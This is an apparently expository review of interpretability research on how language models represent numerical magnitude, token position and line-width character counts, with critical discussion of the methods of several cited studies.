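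The result depends heavily on the method. When AlQuabeh and colleagues looked for the direction that best predicted the numbers themselves, instead of using PCA, the factor rose from 1.05 to about 15 for Mistral 7B and from 0.83 to 2.6 for Llama 2. They argue that this second method pulls the spacing towards the linear values it is fitted to predict. That is reasonable, but PCA also has a weakness, because the direction of greatest variation need not represent size. In Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were barely in order along that direction.

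The order and spacing of numbers inside a model may reflect their length, because larger numbers usually take up more tokens. AlQuabeh and colleagues tested this with random letter strings of matching length. In Pythia 2.8B, the strings produced nearly the same order and spacing as the numbers, so length could explain the whole result for that model. In Llama 2 and GPT-2, the strings were much less orderly than the numbers, so length is a poor explanation for those models.

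### Digits, cycles and spelling

An approximate representation of size cannot explain how models get long sums exactly right. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) first examined the errors models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it compared two numbers that differed in a single digit, it was wrong 6% of the time if they differed in the units, 3% in the tens and 8% in the hundreds. If it were relying on a noisy representation of size, it should have made the fewest errors when the hundreds digit differed, because 121 and 821 are much further apart than 121 and 128.

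Levy and Geva then trained probes that map each digit *v* to a point on a circle:

(cos 2π*v*/10, sin 2π*v*/10)

These probes recovered every digit of a number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% of the time in Mistral. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle succeeded less than 1% of the time. A digit circle contains no information about which digit is larger, since 9 is as close to 0 as to 8.

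To find out whether Llama uses these circles, they flipped its state to the opposite side of one of them, which should change that digit by 5, turning 375 into 325, for example. Given a prompt such as "375 + 0 =", the model wrote exactly the predicted number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A similar edit along a linear direction for the whole value produced the intended number less than 1% of the time. The digit code therefore affects the output, but other information about the number probably does too.

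Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found a periodic pattern in number embeddings, the vectors a model starts from when it processes each token. A periodic code gives a number's position on several cycles of different lengths, much as the hands of a clock together give the time. Using a probe built from sines and cosines, they could almost perfectly identify numbers left out of the probe's training in nearly all the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested. The exception, OLMo 2 32B, still made errors in fewer than 0.4% of additions and subtractions, so good arithmetic does not require embeddings of this kind. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found similar codes in later layers and when numbers appeared in ordinary sentences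 about cooking, medicine and dates.

A periodic pattern is not enough to show that a model has learned anything about digits. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain list of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger pattern of period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe could recover the last digit only from the transformer. Kadlčík and colleagues avoid this problem by testing whether their probe could identify numbers it had not been fitted to.

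Spelling also affects how models treat numbers. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two measures of distance. One was logarithmic, so it depended only on the ratio of the two numbers, and the other was the number of character edits needed to turn one number into the other. Together, the measures explained 73% of the variation in the ratings, compared with 61% for the logarithmic measure alone and 21% for spelling alone. When a linear distance replaced the logarithmic one, the combined figure fell to 57%.

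Confusing how similar two numbers look with how close they are in value can cause practical mistakes. Marjieh and colleagues asked models which of two test tubes, with concentrations of 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to 785. On questions like this, Llama 3.1 8B chose the similar-looking but more distant number 37% of the time, compared with 11% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 0.02% for GPT-4o.

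### Testing models for Weber's law

In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tried to settle the dispute with methods from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical magnitude. Human responses to written numbers also depend on size. Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer found in 1967 that people take longer to say which of two digits is larger when the digits are close in value. Cacioli looked for similar effects in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both trained to follow instructions, and later added Qwen 2.5 7B.

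The first experiment used 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, each placed in five short sentences. Cacioli averaged the states for each number, measured the distance between each of the 325 pairs, and compared the ranking of these distances with the rankings expected under a logarithmic and a linear scale.

The logarithmic prediction fit best in all 16 later layers examined in both main models. It also fit best for durations from a second to a year and for physical distances from a metre to 1,000 kilometres. Across all these comparisons, its correlation with the distances between the models' representations ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. For numbers in Llama, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear prediction. The number of digits explained some of the distances between representations, but much less than the logarithm did. The results for durations and physical distances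 are harder to interpret because the phrases used mixed units. "Two minutes" and "five minutes" are similar durations but also share a word, and shared unit words could produce part of the apparent scale.

In the behavioural test, the models had to pick the larger of two quantities written in different ways, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75% of the time when the quantities differed by 5% and 89% of the time when one was three times the other. Cacioli estimates Llama's Weber fraction at 0.20 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.36), which is within the range of 0.10 to 0.25 found in people.

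Llama resembles people less closely than one would think from that number. An observer with a logarithmic scale and constant noise of σ = 0.2 would compare two magnitudes correctly about 57% of the time if they differed by 5%, and almost always if they differed by a factor of three. Llama did far better than this on the hard comparisons and worse on the easy ones. It may have converted some expressions exactly and failed on others regardless of their size, rather than relying on a noisy sense of magnitude.

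Mistral's Weber fraction was 0.53, and the absolute difference between the quantities predicted its choices better than their ratio. However, it also scored 50% when the question used ordinary digits, because its choice depended on the order of the options. Its Weber fraction may therefore reflect how it handles this kind of question more than its sense of number. Qwen's Weber fraction was 0.18, but with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.53. A version of Llama without instruction training had equally logarithmic spacing but scored 50% on the same task, so the spacing appears before a model learns to answer such questions.

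Both main models performed at chance when comparing durations and distances. Cacioli treats this as a case of orderly internal geometry without the ability to make the comparisons. But the questions required converting units, and the models' states for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" were less alike than their states for different amounts in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test in single units if this happened, but did not. The models may be able to compare durations when both are in seconds.

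In the last experiment, Cacioli pushed the models' internal states along a direction that tracked the logarithm of a number, and compared the effect with pushes in random directions. In layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic geometry was fairly weak, pushing along this direction changed the answer probabilities 4.1 times as much as pushing in random ones. In layer 23, where the geometry was strongest, the factor was only 1.2. Cacioli concludes that the layers with the strongest logarithmic geometry are not the ones the model uses to compare numbers.

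That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The mismatch was slight in Mistral (2.9 against 2.3), and even in layer 5 of Llama the average change was under three percentage points. Cacioli also derived each direction from only 26 averaged states with 4,096 components each, and many different directions fit so few points perfectly. The timing of the edits could also explain the result. Zhu and colleagues found that replacing Mistral's states at the digits affected its output before layer 14, while replacing those at the last token did so after layer 20. By layer 23, attention may already have copied a number's size to where the model uses it, and editing the original would then have little effect, however orderly it was.

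### Approximate size and exact value

The logarithmic and linear findings do not conflict about spacing, because the probes that Zhu and colleagues trained predicted logarithms. Cacioli reconciles the findings by pointing out that a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so a linear probe can succeed on it. This is true, but it isn't needed to reconcile them.

The periodic codes are a more serious challenge, and Cacioli's experiment could hardly have detected them. Of the 16 test numbers above 10, all except the number 15 are multiples of ten, so a cycle of length 10 would put them all at the same point. The check on digits covered only how many digits a number has. Cacioli planned to search for periodic patterns only if the logarithmic and related models fitted badly. They fitted well, so Cacioli did not run the search.

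A model could easily have both a logarithmic code for size and a code for digits. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 300 and 301 is about 700 times smaller than the gap between 1 and 10, so a slightly imprecise code for size would not distinguish 300 from 301. A code for digits would, but it does not show that either number is close to 299. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, 2025) proposes a similar combination. It describes the state for a number *a* as a helix, with one component that grows with *a* and others that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The growing component is proportional to *a*, not to its logarithm, so this account still differs from the logarithmic one about the scale for size.

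Which code matters probably depends on the task. Llama's mistakes fit a digit-by-digit code when Levy and Geva tested it with plain digits, but its accuracy depended on the ratio between the numbers when Cacioli tested it with mixed expressions such as "three dozen". Nobody has yet shown this by disabling one code at a time in the same model and checking which task it gets worse at.

*Beyond the Readout* (2026) tested whether the orderly spacing is only a by-product of preparing to write digits. It removed the directions in a model's state that distinguish the digits the model can output, and the relations between numbers remained in the rest of the state. After states from different kinds of input and different operations were aligned, a search for the nearest match picked the right number from 20 candidates 75.5% of the time, compared with 38.3% in a randomly chosen part of the state and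 5.2% with shuffled labels.

### Does the frequency of numbers explain the spacing?

Cacioli suggests that models develop a logarithmic scale because of how often different numbers occur in text. The efficient-coding argument gives an exactly logarithmic scale only if frequency falls as 1/*s*, where *s* is the number. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents and found that frequency fell as 1/*s*^0.773. Making the slope of the scale proportional to this frequency gives

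m′(*s*) ∝ *s*^(−0.773), so m(*s*) = A*s*^0.227 + B

This is a power scale with an exponent of about 0.23. Cacioli fitted power scales to the models' actual distances and got an exponent of about 0.01, which makes the scale nearly logarithmic. The table shows what share of each scale's total length each range of numbers takes up.

| Scale | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 33% | 33% | 33% |
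| Fitted to the models (*s*^0.01) | 33% | 33% | 34% |
| Predicted from frequencies (*s*^0.227) | 18% | 30% | 51% |
| Linear | 1% | 9% | 90% |

The theory correctly predicts strong compression, but the models compress large numbers more than it predicts from the frequencies. Cacioli responds that any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 in the frequencies gives a roughly logarithmic scale. That range is too wide, since an exponent of 0.5 gives a square-root scale, with 71% of its length between 100 and 1,000. The fitted exponent may also be unreliable. It was 0.01 in all three instruction-trained models, possibly because the fitting procedure had reached its lower limit.

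The prediction also depends on what the code is optimised for. If it minimises squared error, the cube-root rule gives the scale an exponent of 0.74, which is much closer to linear than any scale Cacioli found in the models.

Efficient coding also requires a limited resource, because without one the theory doesn't favour one spacing over another. Cacioli presents language models as a test of whether the statistics of text are enough without biological limits, so the theory needs some other limit to apply to them. Cacioli proposes that this might be the need to fit numbers into the same few thousand dimensions as everything else in the text, but the experiments don't test that proposal.

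A simpler possibility is that the spacing comes from how writers use numbers. They may use 1,000 and 1,100 in similar sentences more often than 1 and 101, although both pairs differ by 100. A model that gives similar states to numbers with similar contexts would then space them roughly by ratio, whether or not that spacing was efficient. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the training text, as Fu and colleagues did for periodic codes. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the periodic pattern survived but probes could no longer recover the last digit. Frequency alone was therefore not enough to produce a usable digit code. The same kind of experiment could show whether the logarithmic scale depends on frequency or context.

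### Larger models and ordinary text

Evidence for periodic codes covers models of very different sizes. Fu and colleagues recovered the last digit of a number almost perfectly from models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters. Logarithmic spacing has less support at large scale. Cacioli tested only models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The evidence for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consists of similarity ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected, which measure a model's answers but not how it stores numbers.

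*NumerosityVLM* (2026) partly replicates earlier findings in newer language models that are built into systems that also process images. For the numbers 1 to 100 in Qwen3 8B, a logarithmic curve explained 95% of the variation along the main direction, while a straight line explained 70%. In a second group of models, which were also worse at counting objects in pictures, the numbers were less clearly ordered and the logarithmic fit varied widely. Even in Qwen3 8B, the main direction accounted for only 30% of the differences between the representations of the numbers.

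The scale is much harder to find in ordinary writing. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined how two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B represent numbers in web text. Linear probes could partly predict a number's order of magnitude (R² of 0.54 to 0.69), but the average states for successive orders of magnitude did not form a clear progression. Yet *NumerosityVLM* found a good logarithmic fit in models including Qwen3 4B. That fit may depend on presenting small numbers in uniform prompts, where little besides their size varies.

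In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) found a similar drop in accuracy in Mistral 7B when they moved from simple prompts to scientific papers. Their probe for a number's logarithm had a typical error of 2.3% in the prompts and 19% in the papers. Numbers in papers can be dates, measurements or section labels, and Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the model may represent these in different parts of its state.

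Probes on the internal states of seven open models compared numbers far more accurately than the models themselves did. The task was to say which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, as with 5.7 × 10² and 580. The probes were right in 94% to 99% of cases, while the models' answers were right in only 50% to 70%. Part of the gap came from the prompt, which gave a single example. Two of the models almost always chose the second number, and giving more examples improved the results. Training the models on the task raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and to 95% when the training also rewarded internal states from which a probe could read the right answer.

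## How a transformer knows its position in the text

Tokens don't come with position numbers, and attention alone doesn't give a model a count of how much text has gone by. Each attention head takes a weighted average, which doesn't depend on the order of the items being averaged. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains that if every token could attend to every other token, shuffling the others would leave the current token's output unchanged. Most transformers therefore have a positional encoding, a rule that feeds information about order into the network.

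### Position vectors and rotary encodings

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions. It adds the vector for position *j* to the code for the token found there:

initial state = token vector + position vector *j*

Absolute position is therefore in the residual stream from the start. In 2023, Adam Yedidia plotted GPT-2's position vectors along their main directions of variation and found that they form a spiral, with neighbouring positions side by side. This was an early example of a feature manifold, a curve or surface along which a model represents a continuous quantity. Because GPT-2 has no learned vector for position 1,025, its context window cannot extend past 1,024 tokens.

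Most open models now use rotary encodings, which act inside attention and add nothing to the residual stream. An attention head scores the relevance of an earlier token by comparing a vector from the current token (the query) with one from the earlier token (the key). A rotary encoding first rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its token's position. If the tokens are at positions *t* and *i*, the angles are *tθ* and *iθ*, and position affects the comparison only through their difference, (*t* − *i*)*θ*. Position therefore has the same effect for tokens 50 and 47 as for tokens 5,050 and 5,047.

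Rotary encodings supply the relative distance between tokens but not how many tokens came before. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) tested how much information about absolute position rotary encodings leave in encoders, transformers whose tokens can attend in both directions. A probe for absolute position reached an R² of only 0.06 to 0.32 with rotary encodings, depending on the layer, compared with 0.99 in the first two layers with position vectors.

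### What the causal mask adds

Models that write text can also get information about position from their causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. Token 10 can attend to ten tokens, including itself, and token 1,000 can attend to a thousand.

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with no positional encoding. The largest predicted text almost as well as a model with learned position vectors, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.10 against 13.05. Probes could not detect position at the start of the network, but by the middle layers they detected it about as accurately as in the model with position vectors. Among models without a causal mask, the one with no positional encoding had a perplexity of 147, compared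 with about 4 for those with encodings.

Haviv and colleagues also shuffled the tokens before a chosen token, which raised the average loss on that token from about 4 to 11. They conclude that the model uses the positional information it acquires. The test shows that word order matters, but it cannot show that the model uses the number of preceding tokens, because shuffling leaves that number unchanged.

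A transformer's outputs carry information about position even before training. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) fed random vectors to an untrained transformer with no positional encoding, and a probe could still estimate each vector's position. An untrained head averages everything so far almost evenly, and the variance of an average of *n* independent values falls as 1/*n*, so later outputs vary less than earlier ones. The lowest layer of a trained model showed nearly the same pattern, though higher layers departed from it. Reading the number of elapsed tokens from a trained model with a probe is therefore weak evidence that training gave the model a counter, unless a probe does worse on an untrained network.

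### A signal that fades with distance

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, show how a single attention head could compute position exactly. Suppose the first token carries a 1 in some component of its vector and every other token carries a 0. At token *n*, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of 1/*n*, so its output is

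(1 + 0 + 0 + … + 0) / *n* = 1/*n*

The output differs at every position, but the differences soon become tiny. From position *n* to the next, it changes by 1/*n* − 1/(*n* + 1), or roughly 1/*n*². A logarithmic code changes by about 1/*n*, so its steps shrink much more slowly.

| Move | Change in 1/*n* | Change in ln *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Token 10 to 11 | 0.009 | 0.095 |
| Token 1,000 to 1,001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
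| Token 100,000 to 100,001 | 0.0000000001 | 0.00001 |

If noise is constant, a logarithmic code follows Weber's law, so the smallest detectable difference grows in proportion to *n*. With the 1/*n* code, that difference grows roughly with the square of *n*, so precision worsens even relative to the length of the text.

Later layers could undo this if the signal were perfectly precise. Kazemnejad and colleagues point out that a large enough MLP can turn 1/*n* back into *n*. But the conversion multiplies any small error by about *n*². An error of one millionth in the head's output becomes an error of one token at position 1,000 and roughly 10,000 tokens at position 100,000. In a logarithmic code, the same error would be a tenth of a token at position 100,000. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) makes the related point that weights must grow rapidly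 with *n* to distinguish neighbouring positions.

In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 1/1,000 and 1/1,001 round to the same value, and later layers can't recover the difference from that value. They could still combine the outputs of several attention heads, since averaging 100 outputs with independent errors would make the error ten times smaller. They could also use clues in the text, such as chapter numbers.

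Uneven attention could help more. Suppose a head gives the first token *A* times as much weight as each of the others. Its output is then

*A* / (*A* + *n* − 1)

With *A* = 1,000, the step from token 1,000 to 1,001 is about 0.00025, which is about 250 times larger than with even attention. Heads with different values of *A* could together cover a wide range of positions about as well as a logarithmic code. This calculation shows that the architecture allows such a code, but trained models may not use it.

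Trained heads don't all spread their attention evenly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, measured how concentrated attention was in a model with 345 million parameters. After 8,192 tokens, the average entropy of its heads' attention was the same as if they had spread it evenly over about 85 tokens.

Some evidence also suggests that the mask alone provides less than a full positional encoding. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) describes models trained on data in which certain positions mattered more than others. With a causal mask and no positional encoding, the models learned to favour the beginning of the sequence but not the end, while models with rotary or sinusoidal encodings learned both. The paper concludes that the mask biases models towards early positions but does not encode position.

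### Where rotary models get absolute position

Models with rotary encodings also have a causal mask, so they should pick up some absolute position from it. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) tested this in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They predicted attention from the distance between tokens, then measured how much more of the variation they could explain by adding absolute position. For the first five tokens, the gain was 25% to 31%. It fell to about 3% for tokens 12 to 24 and 0.3% beyond token 200.

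They trace the effect to two sources. One is the step that makes a head's attention weights add up to 1. It divides each weight by a total over all the tokens so far, which depends on how many there are. Removing the mask, so that every token had the same number of others to attend to, reduced the average effect to between 9% and 35% of its original size. The second source, the residual stream, accounted for the remainder.

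Part of that remainder depends on the first token. Because nothing comes before it, its state is the same in every text that opens with the same start marker, which gives later tokens a fixed reference point. In Llama 3.2 3B with the mask removed, replacing the marker's vector with a random token's cut the remaining effect by 40% at the earliest positions. The split between the two sources is approximate, since these models were trained with a mask and may behave abnormally without one.

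The steep decline after the first few tokens fits a signal that fades with *n*. Position may still be decodable later on, because Ruscio and colleagues measured its influence on attention, not what a probe could recover. They also found no single place where the models store it. Deleting the direction that best predicted position reduced the effect by only 3%, whereas disabling 52 randomly chosen heads reduced it by 17%.

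### Decoding how much a model has written

In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked whether one can tell from a model's internal activity how many tokens of its answer it has produced. They had Llama, Phi-3 and Qwen 2.5 models shorten news sentences and saved this activity at every generated token. They trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 100 units, to predict each token's position in the answer from this activity.

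Position was easiest to read from the output of attention in the second layer, where R² was usually between 0.94 and 0.99 across models from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In the first layer, R² was also high for the attention output alone, but fell to 0.32 or less once the model had added that output to the token's own vector. We would expect this if attention supplies the position and the token's identity initially obscures it.

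The numbering starts at the beginning of the answer, not the prompt, so the model needs a marker there. Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count similarly restarts at each line break. The 1/*n* construction would also work for an answer if a head attended only to the answer's tokens and the first one carried the marker.

These high scores come from very short texts, where counting is easiest. One source sentence had 22 words and the model's summary had seven. Over such a short range, even the 1/*n* signal changes a lot with each token. The probe could also use grammar, since the start of a sentence looks different from its end.

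In Llama 2 13B, Moon and colleagues then picked the units in the second layer's attention output that best predicted the token number and multiplied their values by a constant during generation. When the prompt specified the desired length, multiplying by 10 tended to shorten the summaries and multiplying by −10 tended to lengthen them. For the seven-word summary, the results were six and 19 words. Changing the units that predicted the token number worst had almost no effect.

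This is some evidence that the model uses its count to decide when to stop. However, the least predictive units may have little effect on anything, so a stronger control would have changed units that were just as active but unrelated to position. The edits were also crude, and one summary shrank to "S." In newer models whose heads share keys and values (grouped-query attention), the edits did not reliably control length until the researchers trained the models further on the task.

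### Tens of thousands of tokens

None of these studies shows how precisely a model represents its position deep into a long document. Hu and colleagues ran the longest test. They trained small models on texts of 8,192 tokens, fitted nonlinear probes for absolute position within that length, and then applied the probes to texts four times as long. In the middle layers of two models, one without positional encodings and one with learned biases for relative distance, the probes' error stayed low up to about 16,000 tokens, then grew as positions approached 32,000.

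Despite the growing error, the states beyond token 8,192 may still have contained information about position. The probes were fitted only on states up to that token, so a probe fitted on longer texts might have done better. The models weren't trained on such long texts either, whereas commercial models can have context windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens. How precisely those commercial models encode position 200,000 remains unknown.

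Hu and colleagues also found that a model can work well on long texts even when probes can't easily read its position. Their third model used only the faster rotations of a rotary encoding. Within the training length, probes for its position did just 15% better than a constant guess, compared with 47% for the model without encodings. Yet it found a fact in a text of 512,000 tokens 99% of the time, while the model without encodings succeeded 3% of the time at 128,000. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model without encodings relied too heavily on the positions used in training. With only three models to compare, the link between readable position and performance on long texts is tentative, but the third model's results show that finding a fact doesn't require an accurate count of the tokens before it.

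Another result looks like evidence that position saturates. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated the entropy of Llama 3.2 1B's hidden states, a measure of how much information they hold, at tokens 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 in 262,144 texts. In each layer, entropy rose with the amount of preceding text and then levelled off, after more text in deeper layers. Cho and colleagues infer that each layer can carry only a limited amount of information about the text.

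That plateau says nothing about how well the model encodes position. Each estimate compares states from different texts at the same position, so even a perfect position code would add nothing to it. The information that a state *h* carries about position *n* is

I(*h*; *n*) = H(*h*) − H(*h* | *n*)

where H(*h*) is the entropy of states pooled across positions and H(*h* | *n*) is the average entropy at a fixed position. Cho and colleagues estimated entropies of the second kind only. A limit on total information could still squeeze out position if the model had more useful things to store, but position needs little room. Identifying one of 1,024 positions takes 10 bits, and one of a million takes about 20.

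### Asking a model how long the text is

A model could encode its position accurately and still be unable to report it. In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 50 prompts of different lengths and asked how many tokens each prompt contained. On longer prompts, the models repeatedly guessed certain values, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low, while GPT-5.4 came closest to the true lengths.

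If a model were reading off a steadily increasing count, we wouldn't expect it to repeat answers. Shao and colleagues suspect that the repeated values come from token counts in the training data. Estimates improved when the prompt included the count at an earlier point in the text, especially one near the end. This hint leaves less text to estimate, so the improvement doesn't show that the models gained better access to an internal count.

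Explicit counting also gets harder with length. *TASE* (2025) asked models to count the words or tokens in a sentence, and average accuracy fell sharply as sentences grew from a few tokens to a moderate number. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 began well but then declined, although one model remained accurate up to 250.

Neither test examined the models' internals, so the models could lack an estimate of position, or they could have one and fail to report it. Yuchi and colleagues found the second kind of failure when models compared written numbers. Researchers could check for it here by fitting a probe for position on the same prompts and seeing whether it is more accurate than the model's answers.

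## How a model counts characters to decide when to break a line

Plain-text emails, source code and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line ends, so it needs to track how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, from the first layer to the final prediction.

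Gurnee and colleagues' main example is a sentence about engineers choosing a metal. The prompt never states a line limit, but the first line has 49 characters and would have had 53 with the next word, "the", so the limit must be between 49 and 52. Gurnee and colleagues treat it as 50. The third line has reached 42 characters with the words "also called", which leaves room for eight more. The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten, counting the space before it and the full stop after it. Haiku gives a line break a probability of 0.79. In a second version of the sentence, the metal is tin, which fits.

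Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress using only probes and patching. They trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They then used a feature dictionary, a second network that rewrites the model's state as a sum of a few active features out of ten million, and traced how those features excited or inhibited each other. This revealed separate features for the characters so far, the line width, the characters remaining and the next word. To study these features, the researchers stripped the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

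### From token lengths to a running count

The learned code for each token already contains information about the token's length. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the codes for tokens of 1 to 14 characters, the codes for the different lengths formed a rough circle.

Attention heads in the first layer turn these lengths into a running count, using the last line break as their starting point. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends only to the line break. It then spreads its attention over recent tokens, until the line break is out of reach. If the first phase lasts *s* tokens and the head can reach back over *r* tokens, its output corresponds roughly to

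4*s* characters while it attends only to the line break

4(*s* + *r*) characters once it no longer attends to the line break

because tokens have about four characters on average. The head then adjusts its estimate up or down if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than that.

One of these heads attends to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line and then to the previous four to eight tokens. With *s* = 4 and *r* = 8, its estimate would go from about 16 characters to about 48 as the line grows. This count is very crude on its own, but other heads switch at different points, and the residual stream adds their outputs. Five heads in the first layer jointly predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads use the token lengths to refine the first layer's estimate. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention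 affects the count four times as much as the MLPs do.

The linear probe that reached an R² of 0.985 used the state after these two layers. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, that score would mean a typical error of about five characters. A separate set of probes, trained to identify the exact count, had a typical error of five. This early estimate is too coarse for close cases such as "aluminum," which exceeds the available space by only two characters, and the next few layers make it more precise.

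### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's early-layer states at each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages. The averages form a single twisted curve, called a feature manifold, which looks like a helix in the first three dimensions.

Ten features from the dictionary cover the same curve. Each responds to a limited range of counts and peaks within it, like a tuned neuron. At the word "called", for example, one active feature covers counts of roughly 35 to 55 and another covers 45 to 65. Two features are active at most counts, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between their peaks. Dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges.

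A single dimension would not provide enough resolution to tell neighbouring counts apart. If counts were evenly spaced on a straight line from zero, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers repeatedly rescale their vectors to a similar length, which would erase much of that difference.

Representing counts along a straight line would also make it hard to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying their corresponding components and adding the results. If a count *i* and a width *k* had one component each, the score would be proportional to *i* × *k*, which grows with both numbers instead of peaking when they match.

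A circle solves that problem. Let the count be the point (cos *ωi*, sin *ωi*) and the width the point (cos *ωk*, sin *ωk*), where *ω* is the angle per character. If the head rotates the count forward by an angle of *ωε* before comparing the two, the score becomes

cos(*ω*(*k* − *i* − *ε*))

The score is highest when *ε* characters remain. The same rotation works for every line width.

At the other extreme, the model could give each of the 150 counts its own direction, at right angles to all the others. This would take up 150 dimensions that the model could use for other information. The vector for 41 would also be no more similar to the vector for 42 than to the vector for 141, so a small error in the count would produce a completely different vector.

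A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise between these extremes, and it produces ripples. Ideally, each count's vector would resemble those of its neighbours and be unrelated to the rest. To simplify the mathematics, suppose the counts lie around a circle and *θ* is the angle between two of them. Similarity should then have a sharp peak at *θ* = 0, which requires adding together waves of many frequencies. Each frequency takes two dimensions, so five dimensions have room for only a constant and two waves. For a very sharp peak, the best approximation is

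similarity = (1 + 2 cos *θ* + 2 cos 2*θ*) / 5

This similarity falls from 1 to 0 a fifth of the way around the circle, dips to −0.25, and climbs back to 0.2 on the opposite side. Counts that are far apart therefore have slightly similar representations. Extra dimensions make the main peak narrower, but the ripples remain. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and found it in Haiku's average states, their probes and the features.

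"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" describes the rippled curve as optimal, meaning that it comes as close as possible to the ideal pattern in a given number of dimensions. That doesn't explain how training finds it. The paper also reports a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its near neighbours and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, so the shape can arise without anyone designing it, but a language model's training does not use those forces.

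### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku stores the width of each finished line at the line-break token. It appears to calculate this width much as it does the running count, though with partly different heads. Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how it combines the widths of earlier lines when they differ. It might use the longest, or give more weight to recent ones.

"Boundary heads" in later layers compare the current character count with the stored line width. In the residual stream, the vectors for a count and the matching width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. An attention head multiplies two tokens' vectors by its own learned matrices before comparing them. Gurnee and colleagues found that a boundary head's matrices rotate the count and width curves into alignment, raising the similarity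 to about 1. The head matches each count with a slightly larger width, so it attends strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

A single boundary head would leave the distance to the limit ambiguous. For example, one head the researchers examined gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters remain. Haiku has about three boundary heads in a layer, each with a different offset.

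| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0 to 10, and 15 to 20 |
| Head 1 | 10 to 20 |
| Head 2 | 5 to 15 |

When eight characters are left, as in the aluminum example, heads 0 and 2 contribute most to distinguishing 8 from 7 or 9. The three outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve, and two dimensions capture 92% of its variation. Fewer dimensions are enough here because the heads only need to measure short distances.

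### Deciding whether the next word fits

The model also has to predict the next word before it can tell whether the word fits. About 90% of the way through the network, Haiku represents the number of characters remaining, *i*, and the length of the next token, *j*, in directions almost at right angles, so a single weighted sum of the state's components can approximate *j* − *i*. The line should break when the result is positive. If eight characters remain, "aluminum" needs ten with its space and full stop, which gives 10 − 8 = 2, so the line should break. "Tin" needs only five, which gives 5 − 8 = −3, so it fits.

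Models may also use this arrangement for tasks other than breaking lines. *Transformers learn factored representations* reports that transformers generally learn to represent separate factors at right angles, which makes them somewhat less accurate when the factors are not independent.

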